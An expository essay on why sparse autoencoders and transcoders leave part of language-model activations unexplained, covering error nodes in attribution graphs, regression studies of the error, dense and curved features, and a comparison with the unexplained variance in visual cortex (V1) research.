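The unexplained part also appears in the explanations that researchers build from dictionaries. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) introduced attribution graphs, which show how a language model gets from a prompt to an output. To build one, researchers first replace the network's multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the activation at each token separately, with a transcoder. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it uses sparse latents to predict an MLP's output instead of reconstructing its own input. The graph shows which words of the prompt activated which latents, and which latents raised or lowered the probability of each possible next token.

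The transcoder's predictions are imperfect, so the replacement network would diverge from the original. To prevent this, the researcher computes the differences between the true and predicted MLP outputs on the given prompt and adds them back as error nodes. The graph then reproduces the original network's output on that prompt. *circuit-tracer*, a public software package for building these graphs, computes the direct effect of every active latent, input token and error node on the output.

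An error node has arrows leading out of it but none leading in, because the researcher obtains it by subtraction and has no account of what produced it. Tracing causes backward therefore stops at any error node. Suppose the direct effects on an output add up to 10 units, of which 6 come from one latent, 1 from an input token and 3 from error nodes. Counting only direct effects, 30 percent of the output is unexplained. But if half of the latent's own activity comes from error nodes in earlier layers, another 3 units trace back to errors, and the unexplained share is 60 percent. Modest errors at each layer can therefore leave most of an output unexplained when its causes run through many layers.

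The average error is also a poor guide to the error on a particular prompt. The most interesting prompts often depend on an unusual fact or a rare combination of ideas, and a dictionary is most likely to lack the right latent in these cases. The decisive step of the computation may then be in an error node, even if the transcoder has low error on ordinary text.

In the companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The remaining three quarters do not measure dictionary error, because the method has other limits. It does not explain the network's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, but takes them as given. Some graphs are also too tangled to read even where the errors are small. The one-quarter figure also depends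 on the researchers' own judgment of when they felt they understood something, whereas anyone with the same network and dictionary can recompute the FVU and the rise in loss.

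## What the dictionary error consists of

Researchers tracing causes through an attribution graph have to stop at every error node, so whether they can ever complete the graph depends on what the errors contain. In *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, Anders and Bloom (2024) gave an early list of possible explanations: researchers may be bad at training SAEs, part of the signal may be dense, or the assumptions behind SAEs may be wrong. A more hopeful explanation is that the dictionaries are too small.

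### Missing features, unsuitable structure or poor training

Larger dictionaries leave less error, which suggests that the error consists of features missing from the dictionary. If an activation is a sum of features and a dictionary holds only the most common ones, the rest stay in the error. Templeton and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries. If this explanation is right, nothing is wrong with the method, and more latents and computing power will keep shrinking the error.

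Some of the error may be structure that a sparse dictionary is unsuited to represent because it is not a sum of a few directions. A language model can use its position in the text at every token, so that signal is always present, and a code that allows only a few active latents has little room for it. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, also found that Llama-3.1-8B places the days of the week around a closed curve and colours on a curved surface. A single direction of variable strength can represent how much of something is present, but not a position on a circle.

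The argument that poor training causes the errors is that they appear even where the right dictionary exists. Sparsity penalties shrink the activations of the active latents, and a one-pass encoder can choose the wrong latents. The pressure for sparsity can also distort the dictionary. Suppose that every text about algebra is also about mathematics. An SAE can use two latents for such a text, or it can add the mathematics direction to the algebra latent and leave the mathematics latent inactive. Both options reconstruct the activation equally well, but the second uses one fewer latent, so training favours it. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) confirmed this effect in hundreds of SAEs and suggested that changing their size or sparsity would not be enough to remove it.

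### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues tested how much of the error a linear map can predict from the activation. The error is the activation minus the SAE's output, which is itself a fixed function of the activation, so a complicated enough function would predict the error perfectly. A linear map is a more informative test because it can only pick out directions and rescale them.

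They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and ran the models on 300 texts of 1,024 tokens. They dropped the first 200 tokens of each text, which SAEs reconstruct more easily, and kept about 247,000 activations. They fitted the maps on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

One regression predicts the squared length of the error from a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates:

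$$\lVert e(x)\rVert^2 \approx a \cdot x .$$

The predictor explained between 70 and 95 percent of the variance in error size. However, in a comparison across layers, its score was low in the first few layers and fell steeply in the last few. Simpler predictors, such as token identity or activation length, did much worse except in the earliest layers.

A sum of sparse features would produce this result. Suppose three features point at right angles to one another and have strengths of 1, 2 and 3 when active. An activation $x$ with the first and third features has a squared length of 1 + 9 = 10. If $a$ is the sum of the three directions, each multiplied by its strength, then $a \cdot x$ is also 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10. The prediction is exact for every combination of these features, but it gets worse if their strengths vary or their directions overlap. Engels and colleagues therefore took the high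 scores as a sign that the error consists largely of features the SAE has not learned. This inference could be wrong, because any direction in the activation that marks difficult text would also predict larger errors, whatever the errors contain.

The other regression predicts the whole error vector:

$$e(x) \approx Bx ,$$

where $B$ is a square matrix. Its $R^2$ ranged from 15 to 72 percent and fell as dictionaries became wider or used more active latents. If a dictionary has nothing for one coordinate of the activation, the error in that coordinate equals the coordinate itself, and $B$ can copy it exactly. A high score therefore suggests that the SAE largely ignores some group of directions.

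However, shrinkage is also linearly predictable. If the SAE rebuilds everything at 90 percent of its proper size, the error is a tenth of the activation, and $B$ only has to multiply by 0.1. The Gemma reconstructions were about 10 percent too short. If uniform shrinkage explained the predicted error, the prediction would point in almost the same direction as the activation. Engels and colleagues found a cosine of only about 0.5 between the two, so roughly a quarter of the prediction's squared length lay along the activation. Uniform shrinkage cannot account for the rest, though shrinkage that differs between latents could account for some of it.

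### The part that a linear map cannot predict

Adding the predicted error back to the SAE's reconstruction leaves a remainder that Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2\big(x,\; \hat x + Bx\big) .$$

In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the part of the error that the linear map could not predict stayed about the same as the dictionary grew, provided the number of active latents was fixed. Suppose a small dictionary leaves 30 percent of the variance unexplained and the map predicts half of that, which leaves 15 percent. A wider dictionary might leave 22 percent unexplained, of which the map predicts only about a third. That again leaves about 15 percent, so the extra width has reduced only the predictable part. Engels and colleagues saw the same pattern in a sample of individual tokens. In some other layers the unpredictable part shrank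 with width, and it also shrank when the SAE could use more active latents.

The power law fitted to the total error levelled off above the nonlinear part. If this extrapolation holds, even a very large dictionary would leave some error that a linear map could predict.

To find out whether the two parts differ in kind, they trained a new SAE on each part of the error from an SAE with 16,000 latents, where the two parts were about equal in size. The new SAEs left 54 percent of the variance unexplained for the linear part and 59 percent for the nonlinear part. They also had a language model describe each new latent and then use the description to predict which texts would activate it. These predictions were about 5 percentage points more accurate for latents from the linear part. Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are small and come from a single SAE. The large unexplained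 share of the linear part is at least as striking, because an SAE should do well on a collection of missing sparse features unless most of them are too rare for it to learn.

Nonlinear error also harms the network's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction and ran the rest of the network, each part restored the predictions roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have restored slightly more for its size.

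They also tested whether the encoder caused the error. Gradient pursuit keeps the trained dictionary but replaces the one-pass encoder with a search that selects latents one at a time and readjusts their strengths. With the same number of active latents, it lowered the total FVU by 3 to 5 percent and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. The encoder's single pass therefore explains little of the error. The search can't correct a badly trained dictionary, so the result doesn't rule out the training method as a cause.

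Part of the error may have come from earlier in the network. The activation after layer 20 is the activation after layer 19 plus what layer 20's attention and MLP add. Engels and colleagues used SAE reconstructions of these parts to predict 4 to 14 percent of the nonlinear error and 6 to 10 percent of the whole error. This may help researchers who build attribution graphs by identifying a few of the error's causes, but most of the error remains untraced.

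### What the interpretation assumes

The regressions show that one part of the error is linearly predictable and that the other hardly changes with width. To say what the parts consist of, Engels and colleagues needed a model of activations. They supposed that an activation is a sparse sum of linear features plus a dense remainder, and that an SAE with $m$ latents learns the $m$ commonest features imperfectly. The error then has three sources:

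$$e(x) = \underbrace{\sum_{i>m} w_i\,y_i}_{\text{absent features}} \;+\; \text{Dense}(x) \;+\; \text{Introduced}(x) .$$

Here $y_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its strength. $\text{Dense}(x)$ could be noise, a nonlinear feature or anything else that does not lie along a few directions. $\text{Introduced}(x)$ is the error the SAE makes on features it has learned, for example by giving them the wrong strength. In this model, the linearly predictable part of the error is mostly dense signal and features the SAE has not learned, and the nonlinear part is mostly introduced by the SAE. Each of the three readings would then be correct for one part of the error.

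This division depends on two assumptions that could not be checked on real activations. One is that a linear map can't predict any of the introduced error. The other is that the absent features and the dense signal lie nearly at right angles to the learned features, so that a linear map can separate them.

The second assumption can fail, as a small example shows. Suppose three features lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, so their directions sum to zero, and the dictionary has learned only the first two. The ideal map would return zero for the two learned directions and copy the third. But the third direction is minus the sum of the other two, so a linear map that returns zero for those must also return zero for the third. The missing feature is therefore counted in the nonlinear part, though it is an ordinary linear feature that a larger dictionary could learn. A network with a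 few thousand coordinates and many more features must have linearly dependent directions like these.

Engels and colleagues tested the method on artificial data in which they controlled the sources of error. First they treated an SAE's reconstructions as activations, deleted some latents to imitate absent features, and added noise to imitate dense and introduced error. Their estimates of these two errors followed the added noise, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 respectively. Then they built activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at a time. The method failed on this data. Even without added noise, the linear map could not recover all of the absent features, and the unrecovered share varied with how many were absent.

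They consider random directions a poor imitation of real activations, which have more structure. Their view is also supported by the nonlinear part staying constant in the real dictionaries, whereas it changed with the number of missing features in the failed test. Still, they measured the constant part, and its origin in the SAE remains a hypothesis. If real features overlap more than an SAE's latents do, some of the "introduced" error may consist of features that no dictionary has captured.

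### Errors that do more damage than random ones

Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, measured how much more SAE errors disturb a network than random errors of the same size. In GPT-2 small, Gurnee replaced activations with their SAE reconstructions and, for comparison, with randomly chosen points at the same distance from the original. The measure was the KL divergence, which compares the network's whole list of next-token probabilities before and after the change:

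$$\text{KL} = \sum_t p_t \ln\frac{p_t}{q_t} ,$$

where $p_t$ is the original probability of token $t$ and $q_t$ the new one. If two tokens had a probability of 0.5 each and the change moves them to 0.4 and 0.6, the KL divergence is about 0.02. Unlike the loss, it registers changes to every token, including those that did not come next.

Across 2 million tokens, the SAE reconstructions of the network's main activations produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much divergence as the random points. For the outputs of attention layers, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Shrinkage was not the cause, because rescaling the original activation to the reconstruction's length had almost no effect. Many reconstructions produced no more divergence than a typical random point, while others produced far more.

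Gurnee suggested that the random points might be an unfair baseline. If a network used only 500 of its 1,000 dimensions, for example, a random error of the same length as the SAE error would have half its squared length in unused dimensions, so its effective length would be 71 percent of the SAE error's. Heimersheim and Mendel tried to make the comparison fairer by moving from one activation towards another. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, showed that this baseline was too harsh, because moving towards another activation partly erases the original one. They instead used the difference between two unrelated activations, which varies in the same directions as real activations without subtracting the one under test.

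The SAE errors no longer looked exceptional against this baseline. In layer 6 of GPT-2 small, they had nearly the same effect as the baseline changes, but the agreement varied between layers, and Lee and Heimersheim did not explain why. Missing features, dense signals and badly estimated strengths would all lie in directions in which activations normally vary, so Gurnee's ratio can't show which interpretation is correct.

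Lee and Heimersheim also tested end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the network's output as well as, or instead of, the activation. These typically have large reconstruction errors that barely affect the output. Moving the activation along these errors changed the output little until the displacement reached about 50, after which the divergence rose sharply. For comparison, the average distance between two activations was about 82. Some of the unexplained variance in an activation may therefore have little effect on the network's output, and changing the training objective can move the error into that part.

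### Dense latents

Many SAEs contain latents that are active on more than a tenth of tokens, although the training objective discourages this. These latents often come in pairs with almost exactly opposite directions. Gao and colleagues saw such pairs in GPT-2 small and suspected that optimization had failed, leaving one latent to cancel the other's errors.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this suspicion on Gemma 2 2B. They deleted the subspace spanned by one SAE's dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. When they instead deleted the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents formed as before. Longer training did not remove the dense latents either. The dense signal is therefore in the network's activations, and an SAE will learn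 dense latents wherever such a signal is present.

On this account, the pairs arise because a latent can't be negative. An SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative along a line, one for each side of zero. Only one of them has to be active at a time.

Sun and colleagues identified what some of the dense latents do. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Others make the network more likely to predict tokens that begin with a particular letter. These are dense only in the network's final layer, where they make up a fifth of the dense latents. One pair tracks how uncertain the network's prediction is, and removing it changed that uncertainty. The researchers explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and suspected that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

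Dense latents are part of what an SAE captures, so they aren't dark matter themselves, but they add to the error indirectly because each takes one of the few active places on many tokens. Gurnee noted that position in GPT-2 small occupies about 20 dimensions, so reconstructing it exactly would take about 20 active latents. In an SAE with 60 active latents per token, that would leave 40 for the content of the text. Trained SAEs use fewer than 20 for position, so part of the position signal goes into the error, where a linear map could predict it. This fits the linear error that Engels and colleagues expect to persist in very large dictionaries, and it is why they proposed giving SAEs a small dense channel that does not count against sparsity.

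### Curved and multidimensional features

A circle shows what happens when a feature needs more than one direction. Suppose a feature takes values evenly around a circle of radius 1, and the SAE has $n$ latents pointing at equal intervals around it. If only one latent may be active, the best it can do is pick the nearest direction and scale it, and the average squared error is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n} .$$

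If only one latent can be active at a time, an SAE with 4 latents leaves 18 percent of the circle's variance unexplained, one with 8 leaves 5 percent, and one with 16 leaves about 1.3 percent. If two latents can be active at once, 4 latents at right angles reconstruct every point exactly. An SAE can therefore represent a circle with many latents that are each active on a small arc, or with a few that are active more often. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on a circle with a sparsity penalty can slightly lower their total loss by adding latents for smaller and smaller arcs, a pattern known as tiling.

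The error on a circle falls by a factor of about four each time the number of latents, $n$, doubles. On a surface of $d$ dimensions, the error falls as $n^{-2/d}$, which is much slower when $d$ is large. A nine-dimensional surface gives an exponent of 0.22, about the value that Gao and colleagues measured for GPT-4. Curved features can therefore produce the same slow power law as a long tail of rare features, although this match doesn't prove anything about GPT-4's features.

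Bhalla and colleagues studied curved features in Llama-3.1-8B by training SAEs of five designs on layer 19 and keeping those that explained more than 85 percent of the variance. For curves such as years, temperatures and days of the week, they added latents one at a time to reconstruct the curve and counted how many they needed. The reconstruction kept improving after the number of latents was well above the number of dimensions the curve occupies, so the SAEs had spread each curve over many overlapping latents. For years, some latents responded to the last digit and became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. The network uses these curves, since moving an activation smoothly from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed its output smoothly.

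These results do more to explain why single latents are hard to interpret than why the error exists. Bhalla and colleagues point out that an SAE that reconstructs an activation well must preserve the curves in it, however many latents it uses. The curves would add to the error only by using up the limited number of active latents.

The relations between features matter in another way. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-2 responds differently to artificial activations, made by adding up SAE latents, than to its own. Small changes around a real activation hardly affect the network's output, but the artificial activations lacked this stable region, even when the mixture of latents imitated the statistics of real ones. An activation therefore seems to be more than a set of independent latents.

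### Probes on activations and on latents

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as whether a sentence is about sport, from a network's activations. The activation is the SAE's reconstruction plus the error, but the latents determine only the reconstruction. If a probe on the activation is more accurate than a probe on the latents, the SAE has lost information that the classifier could use.

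Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes for 113 classification tasks on the SAE latents that differed most between the classes. On average, these probes did worse than logistic regression on the model's activations in every regime tested, although the researchers had expected the latents to help when conditions for training a probe were difficult. Using only a few latents also handicaps the SAE probe, so the gap in performance does not measure how much information the error contains.

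*SynthSAEBench* (2026) repeats the comparison on artificial activations whose features the experimenters know. It scores each method by F1, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of hits that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. Logistic regression on the activations reached 0.974, and the best SAE about 0.88. The test covered the 4,096 most frequent features, so rarity is not a good explanation for the gap. The linear probes were almost perfect, so the information lay along directions that a linear method could read. This is the clearest evidence that SAE training itself loses something. The probes had an advantage because they learned from labels and the SAE did not, but an SAE that had found the right features would have matched the probes without labels.

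Poor training can explain unstable or misleading latents even where it does not explain the missing variance. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on the size of the active latents to their GPT-2 SAEs, the share of the 50 most important latents that recurred in a second training run rose from 6 to 95 percent, but the unexplained content variance stayed at about 14 percent.

### Observations that would separate the readings

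The readings make different predictions about what happens when researchers change one thing about an SAE and hold the rest fixed.

| Change | If features are missing | If the structure is unsuitable | If training is at fault | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widen the dictionary, with the same number of active latents | All of the error keeps falling | Error falls very slowly or levels off | Error levels off | Total falls, but the nonlinear part stays constant in middle layers |
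| Search for better latents in the same dictionary | Little change | Little change | Error falls if the encoder is at fault | Total falls by 3 to 5 percent |
| Add a dense channel or multidimensional elements, without allowing more active numbers | Little change | Error falls sharply | Little change | Removing one dense direction cuts the content error by a third in Qwen-2.5-7B and by under 5 percent in other models |
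| Train on artificial sums of single directions | No loss on frequent features | No loss | Loss remains | Probes on activations beat the best SAE |

Adding new kinds of element to a dictionary can distinguish unsuitable structure from poor training, whereas widening it can't, because either problem could produce a floor. If a dictionary with a dense channel and multidimensional elements left much less error than an ordinary one with the same budget, the ordinary one must have been too restricted, whatever its training. The budget has to count every active number, since a two-dimensional element uses two numbers and would have an unfair advantage if it counted as one latent. Delisle and Tan's experiment, a small version of this test, handled a single dense direction separately. It suggests that the largest dense direction accounts for little of the error in most models, but it doesn't show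 how much the many weaker ones account for together.

The explanation that the error comes from training is the hardest to rule out. If a new training method lowers the error, some of the old error came from the old method, but if it fails, another method might still succeed. With artificial activations, researchers know the right dictionary in advance and can measure how far training falls short of it. But the results carry over to a language model only if the artificial features overlap and occur together as the real ones do, a limitation Engels and colleagues also ran into when they used random directions.

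## Where the comparison between V1 and neural networks holds

Researchers who study language models often trace their ideas to visual neuroscience. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) describes Olshausen and Field's sparse coding as an early account, under another name, of superposition, the idea that a network can represent more features than it has neurons if only a few features are active at a time. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), Lee Sharkey argued that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain networks by their internal workings, inherited its framework from computational neuroscience and related work on artificial networks. In his view, researchers who collect the inputs that activate a unit most strongly are doing basically what Hubel and Wiesel did in 1959.

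A commenter on Sharkey's post with a background in neuroscience found some of these parallels superficial. Interpretability researchers and neuroscientists both switch components off to see what changes, but so do experimenters in nearly every science. The commenter thought the idea that neural networks organize themselves to encode information efficiently did come from neuroscience, where Barlow had proposed it for sensory neurons.

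Chris Olah has mostly stressed the differences. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the advantages that make his job easier than a neuroscientist's. In 2026 he spoke by video to neuroscientists at the Cosyne conference in Lisbon. The talk is not online, but *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026) gives one attendee's account. As the attendee understood it, Olah argued that language models are easier to study than brains, so scientists who can't understand the models probably can't understand the brain either. The attendee agreed but thought Olah had misjudged his audience, because many scientists whose main interest was intelligent systems had already left for AI research.

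Olshausen's arguments from 2004 and 2005 are about brains. None of these writers compares his and Field's 85 percent figure with the dark matter of SAEs. The comparison here combines the two literatures, so its inferences are new except where a source is named.

### Predicting and copying

An SAE, unlike a model of a V1 neuron, could explain 100 percent of the variance by copying its input. Christopher Potts notes in *Methodological disaster zone* (2026) that an SAE without any pressure towards sparsity could learn to do roughly this, which would make it accurate but useless.

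Suppose an activation is (2, −1, 0.5) and the SAE has six latents, one for the positive and one for the negative side of each coordinate. With three active latents, it copies the activation exactly. With two, it drops the 0.5, which leaves a squared error of 0.25 out of 5.25, or 5 percent. With one, it also drops the −1, and the error rises to 1.25, or 24 percent. This error comes entirely from the limit on active latents, whereas the error in a V1 model measures how much of the neuron's behaviour the model gets wrong.

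V1 researchers ask which computation turns the input into the response. For a language model, running the network answers that question exactly. Olah points out that he has every connection and its strength, whereas a neuroscientist with a complete wiring diagram would still not know which connections excite and which inhibit. Carandini and colleagues tested knowledge about the visual system by prediction. Language models pass that test trivially, since the network is a perfect model of itself, but they remain hard to understand. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes the two fields as swapping roles, with neuroscientists now ranking models by how well they predict neural responses, on platforms such as Brain-Score, while some machine learning researchers try to explain systems that already predict well.

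The closest counterpart of a receptive field model is a language model's description of a single latent. Researchers score the description by how well it predicts where the latent will be active, but *Automated Interpretability Metrics* reports that such scores do not distinguish trained networks from random ones.

Canatar and colleagues found something similar in V1, where networks with random weights predicted responses almost as well as trained ones. They used the random networks as models of V1, so their result shows that a network can fit V1 responses well without having learned to see. The language model study was instead trying to explain the random network itself, and its result shows that a good description of a latent does not prove that the latent reflects anything the network learned.

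Neuroscientists can also break recorded activity into parts, as SAE researchers do. A Harvard team developed a method called DUNL that separates the sources mixed together in neural activity, which the Kempner Institute's *Mechanistic Interpretability* compares to picking out the instruments in an orchestra. If researchers applied a sparse dictionary to recordings from many V1 neurons at once, the activity it failed to reconstruct would match dark matter much more closely than the 85 percent does, though it would still include noise.

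### Noise and missing units

An SAE's error contains no trial-to-trial noise. Even the unstructured noise that Gao and colleagues suspected in activations would be identical each time the model processed the same text. V1 responses also depend on the animal's state, which varies between trials and has no direct counterpart in a language model. The model's response to a token depends on the earlier text, but that text is part of the recorded input.

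A V1 score therefore has to be a share of explainable variance before anyone can compare it with an SAE's. The best networks leave 44 percent of the explainable variance in macaque V1 unexplained, while SAEs with about 60 active latents leave roughly a tenth to a third of the activation variance unexplained. Even so, the lower SAE figure doesn't show that language models are better understood, because an SAE reconstructs activations it receives as input, whereas a V1 network has to predict neural responses from the image.

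Researchers can also record every unit in an artificial network. Olah described recording each neuron's response to millions of stimuli and returning later to the same neurons. He compared the roughly 150 million neurons of human V1 with about 1,000 in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, few enough to study one by one. Neuroscientists have had to build better instruments. Olshausen, in *What the other 85% of V1 is doing*, offered silicon polytrodes, probes that record many cells at once, as a reason for hope.

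Better sampling has made the textbook account look worse. Lab Manager's *Visual Neurons Don't Work the Way Scientists Thought, Study Finds* describes an analysis of about 60,000 visual neurons recorded for the Allen Brain Observatory. Fewer than 10 percent responded as the textbook model predicts. About two thirds of the rest responded reliably, but in more specialized ways. The others, nearly a third of all the neurons, did not respond reliably to any stimulus in the experiment, so by this count they would have no stimulus-based description.

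### Rare features and quiet neurons

An SAE tends to miss rare features, even though it misses no neurons. In 8 billion training tokens, a feature active on one token in a thousand appears 8 million times, while a feature active on one token in a billion appears about eight times. The SAE has a limited number of latents, and assigning one to the common feature reduces the average error far more. Electrode recordings are likewise biased toward neurons that fire often.

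The comparison fails when researchers try to count what they missed. A quiet neuron is a physical cell, so a microscope may find it where an electrode did not, but nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against. Engels and colleagues describe a partial solution by Karvonen and colleagues, who used networks trained on board games. The relevant features of a board position are known, so they could measure the proportion that an SAE had learned. For ordinary text, Potts asks whether concepts missing from an SAE are also missing from the model. With SAEs, the only way to find out is to train again with different settings. He estimates that training Google's Gemma Scope collection once would cost at least $210,000 in computing alone.

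A larger dictionary doesn't necessarily cover proportionally more features. Bussmann and colleagues, whose results Engels and colleagues summarize, found that the new latents in larger SAEs either represent features that the smaller SAE lacked or are narrower versions of features it already had. If a dictionary grows from 10,000 latents to 20,000 and 6,000 of the new ones are narrower versions, only 4,000 represent something new. In contrast, increasing the number of recorded neurons from 10,000 to 20,000 always adds 10,000 new neurons.

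### Averages and chosen examples

In both fields an average score can hide failures on the hard cases. The correlations that Olshausen plotted for 20 cat cells ranged from 0.03 to 0.79, so the median is a poor guide to any one cell. For SAEs the hard cases are stretches of text, and larger SAEs mostly do poorly on the same ones as smaller SAEs. Suppose an SAE's error is 10 percent on 90 percent of tokens and 80 percent on the rest, with equal variance on every token. The average error is 17 percent, but the error is nearly five times as large on the hard tokens, which may be the ones that interest a researcher most.

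Olshausen's complaint that neuroscience emphasizes "telling a story" also applies to interpretability. A commenter on his post quotes Sharkey's observation that both fields reward the discovery of a single striking unit. Sharkey's examples are the "Jennifer Aniston" neuron, reported in the human brain in 2005, and a "Donald Trump" neuron, reported in an artificial network in 2021.

Potts makes a similar complaint about SAEs. He says researchers start with a hunch about which features should appear, and if those features don't appear, they change the set-up and try again. He calls this an informal kind of supervised learning, although the main attraction of SAEs is that they are supposed to find features without being told what to look for. He thinks researchers generally care less about measures of reconstruction than about how interpretable the features look.

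The best-known demonstration is Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 version of Anthropic's model. Researchers strengthened latents related to the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model brought the bridge into every answer. This shows that those latents influence the output, which is more than a receptive field map shows about a neuron, but it doesn't show how often such interventions work. On the AxBench benchmark, SAEs steered models less well than simple methods did, though a later paper argued that SAEs can outperform those methods.

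Selecting good examples does more harm in SAE research than in V1 research in one respect, because SAE latents depend on training, while a V1 neuron exists however a physiologist describes it. Potts points out that a penalty on the total size of the latents doesn't favour one latent at strength 1 over two latents at strength 0.5 that together represent the same concept. Even two dictionaries with no reconstruction error and equal sparsity could divide the same activations differently.

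### More of the same or different in kind

The disagreement between Olshausen and his critics has a close parallel in SAE research. Rust and Movshon expected known mechanisms to account for what the V1 models missed, while Olshausen expected scientists to need another kind of theory. SAE researchers disagree about whether the SAEs' reconstruction error consists mainly of more features like those already found. Engels and colleagues cite Lewis Smith's argument that the evidence supports only a weak hypothesis, that some of a network's features are directions and others are not.

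They also tested whether the two parts of the error differ in kind. Across 329 SAEs, they used the activation to predict the size of several vectors, including the activation itself, its reconstruction and each part of the error. The size of the nonlinear part was the hardest to predict. A sum of sparse features should have a predictable size, so they took this as a sign that the nonlinear part contains fewer unlearned features.

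In both fields, most of the progress has come from familiar kinds of elements. In macaque V1, a large bank of striped filters predicted responses almost as well as the deep networks did. Wider dictionaries keep reducing the part of the error that a linear map can predict. But V1 researchers can test a new kind of element, whatever its form, by checking whether it improves predictions. SAE researchers also have to judge whether the new elements mean anything, because a flexible enough dictionary could reduce the error by copying the activation.

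Adam Shai, commenting on Sharkey's post, argued that neuroscientists could blame their slow progress on the difficulty of measuring brains, but interpretability researchers can easily experiment on language models and have still not got very far. He took this as weak evidence that the framework the two fields share is wrong. Sharkey replied that he thought current ideas were closer to the right framework than Shai did, and that neuroscience's slow progress was no reason to look for a very different one. Language models may also be hard to understand for other reasons, such as their size, which would weaken Shai's argument.

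### The 85 percent calculation applied to a dictionary

For an SAE, the counterpart of Olshausen and Field's product would be the share of latents with a tested explanation multiplied by the share of activation variance the SAE explains. Suppose researchers have tested explanations for 20,000 of a dictionary's 100,000 latents, and the dictionary explains 75 percent of the variance. The product is 0.2 × 0.75, or 15 percent, the same as their estimate for V1.

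The match is a coincidence of invented numbers, and other invented dictionaries show how little it means:

| Dictionary | Latents | Explained latents | Variance explained | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100,000 | 20,000 | 75% | 15% |
| Larger, with the same explanations | 400,000 | 20,000 | 80% | 4% |
| Smaller, with every latent explained | 20,000 | 20,000 | 65% | 65% |

Researchers' score would fall from 15 to 4 percent if they moved to the larger dictionary, even though they would know as much as before and reconstruct the activations more accurately. With the small dictionary, they would score 65 percent. Neuroscientists can't change their score by choosing how many neurons to explain, because the number of neurons in V1 is fixed.

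The product also means something different in V1 than in a dictionary. In V1 it is an average over neurons, in which 40 percent of them count at about 35 percent each and the rest count as zero. The 75 percent in the hypothetical dictionary comes from all its latents together, and some contribute far more than others. The 20,000 explained latents might supply 45 of the 75 points if they are the most active ones, but only 2 if they are rare ones chosen for their interest.

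The product also omits how well the explanations work. A fairer test would replace each explained latent's value with the one its description predicts from the text, set all other latents to zero, rebuild the activation and measure the variance explained. If the explained latents contribute 45 percentage points of the variance explained and the descriptions predict half of the variance in each, the result would be about 22 percent, provided the latents' contributions are uncorrelated. Like the V1 figure, this result would measure how much activity researchers can predict from the input with an explanation they can state. It would still weight the latents by their variance, whereas Olshausen and Field counted every neuron equally.

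A method that leaves no reconstruction error can still leave part of a network unexplained. Sharkey favours exploring parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into components that must add up to the original weights. In his view this rules out missing mechanisms, and at worst some components are less simple than they could be. Commenters on his post objected that researchers might explain many small components and be left with a large one they can't. The variance term in the product would then be 100 percent by construction, and gaps in the researchers' understanding would lower only the share of components explained.

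### Whether variance measures importance

Variance measures how large a signal is, while its importance depends on what later stages do with it. For a small error $e$ in an activation, the change in some output $y$ is approximately

$$\Delta y \approx g \cdot e ,$$

where $g$ lists how strongly $y$ depends on each coordinate. Suppose an activation has two coordinates and $g = (0, 5)$. An error of (10, 0) has a squared length of 100 and no effect on the output. An error of (0, 1) has a squared length of 1 and changes the output by 5.

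Researchers can calculate $g$ for a language model, or substitute the rebuilt activation and observe the effect on the model's output. Delisle and Tan's Qwen dictionary left far less of the total variance unexplained than their Gemma dictionary but did more damage when its rebuilt activations were substituted. The end-to-end SAEs that Lee and Heimersheim tested had large errors that barely affected the output.

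A dictionary can also leave little variance unexplained and still miss most of a network's features. Olah estimated that a dictionary of 13 million features missed about 99 percent of those in the network. The missing features may be so rare that they account for very little of the variance.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be tested by replacing a network's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measuring how the network's output changes. Nobody can run this test in V1. Olah notes that neuroscientists can use light to silence neurons or make them fire. But to repeat the SAE test, they would have to make all of V1 fire as a model predicts and then test what the animal saw. Without that, they have to reason about what later visual areas need from V1.

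In V1, the amount of unexplained variance may be a poor guide to how much it matters. Shared changes in gain can account for most of a strongly driven neuron's trial-to-trial variance without preventing a later area from distinguishing which pattern was present. A small remainder, however, may include an important response. Suppose a neuron's response varies with contrast, with a variance of 1, and the neuron also fires 10 extra spikes for one particular image in a thousand. The extra spikes add a variance of about 0.1, so a model that follows contrast alone explains 91 percent of the variance but misses the only response that distinguishes that image from the others.

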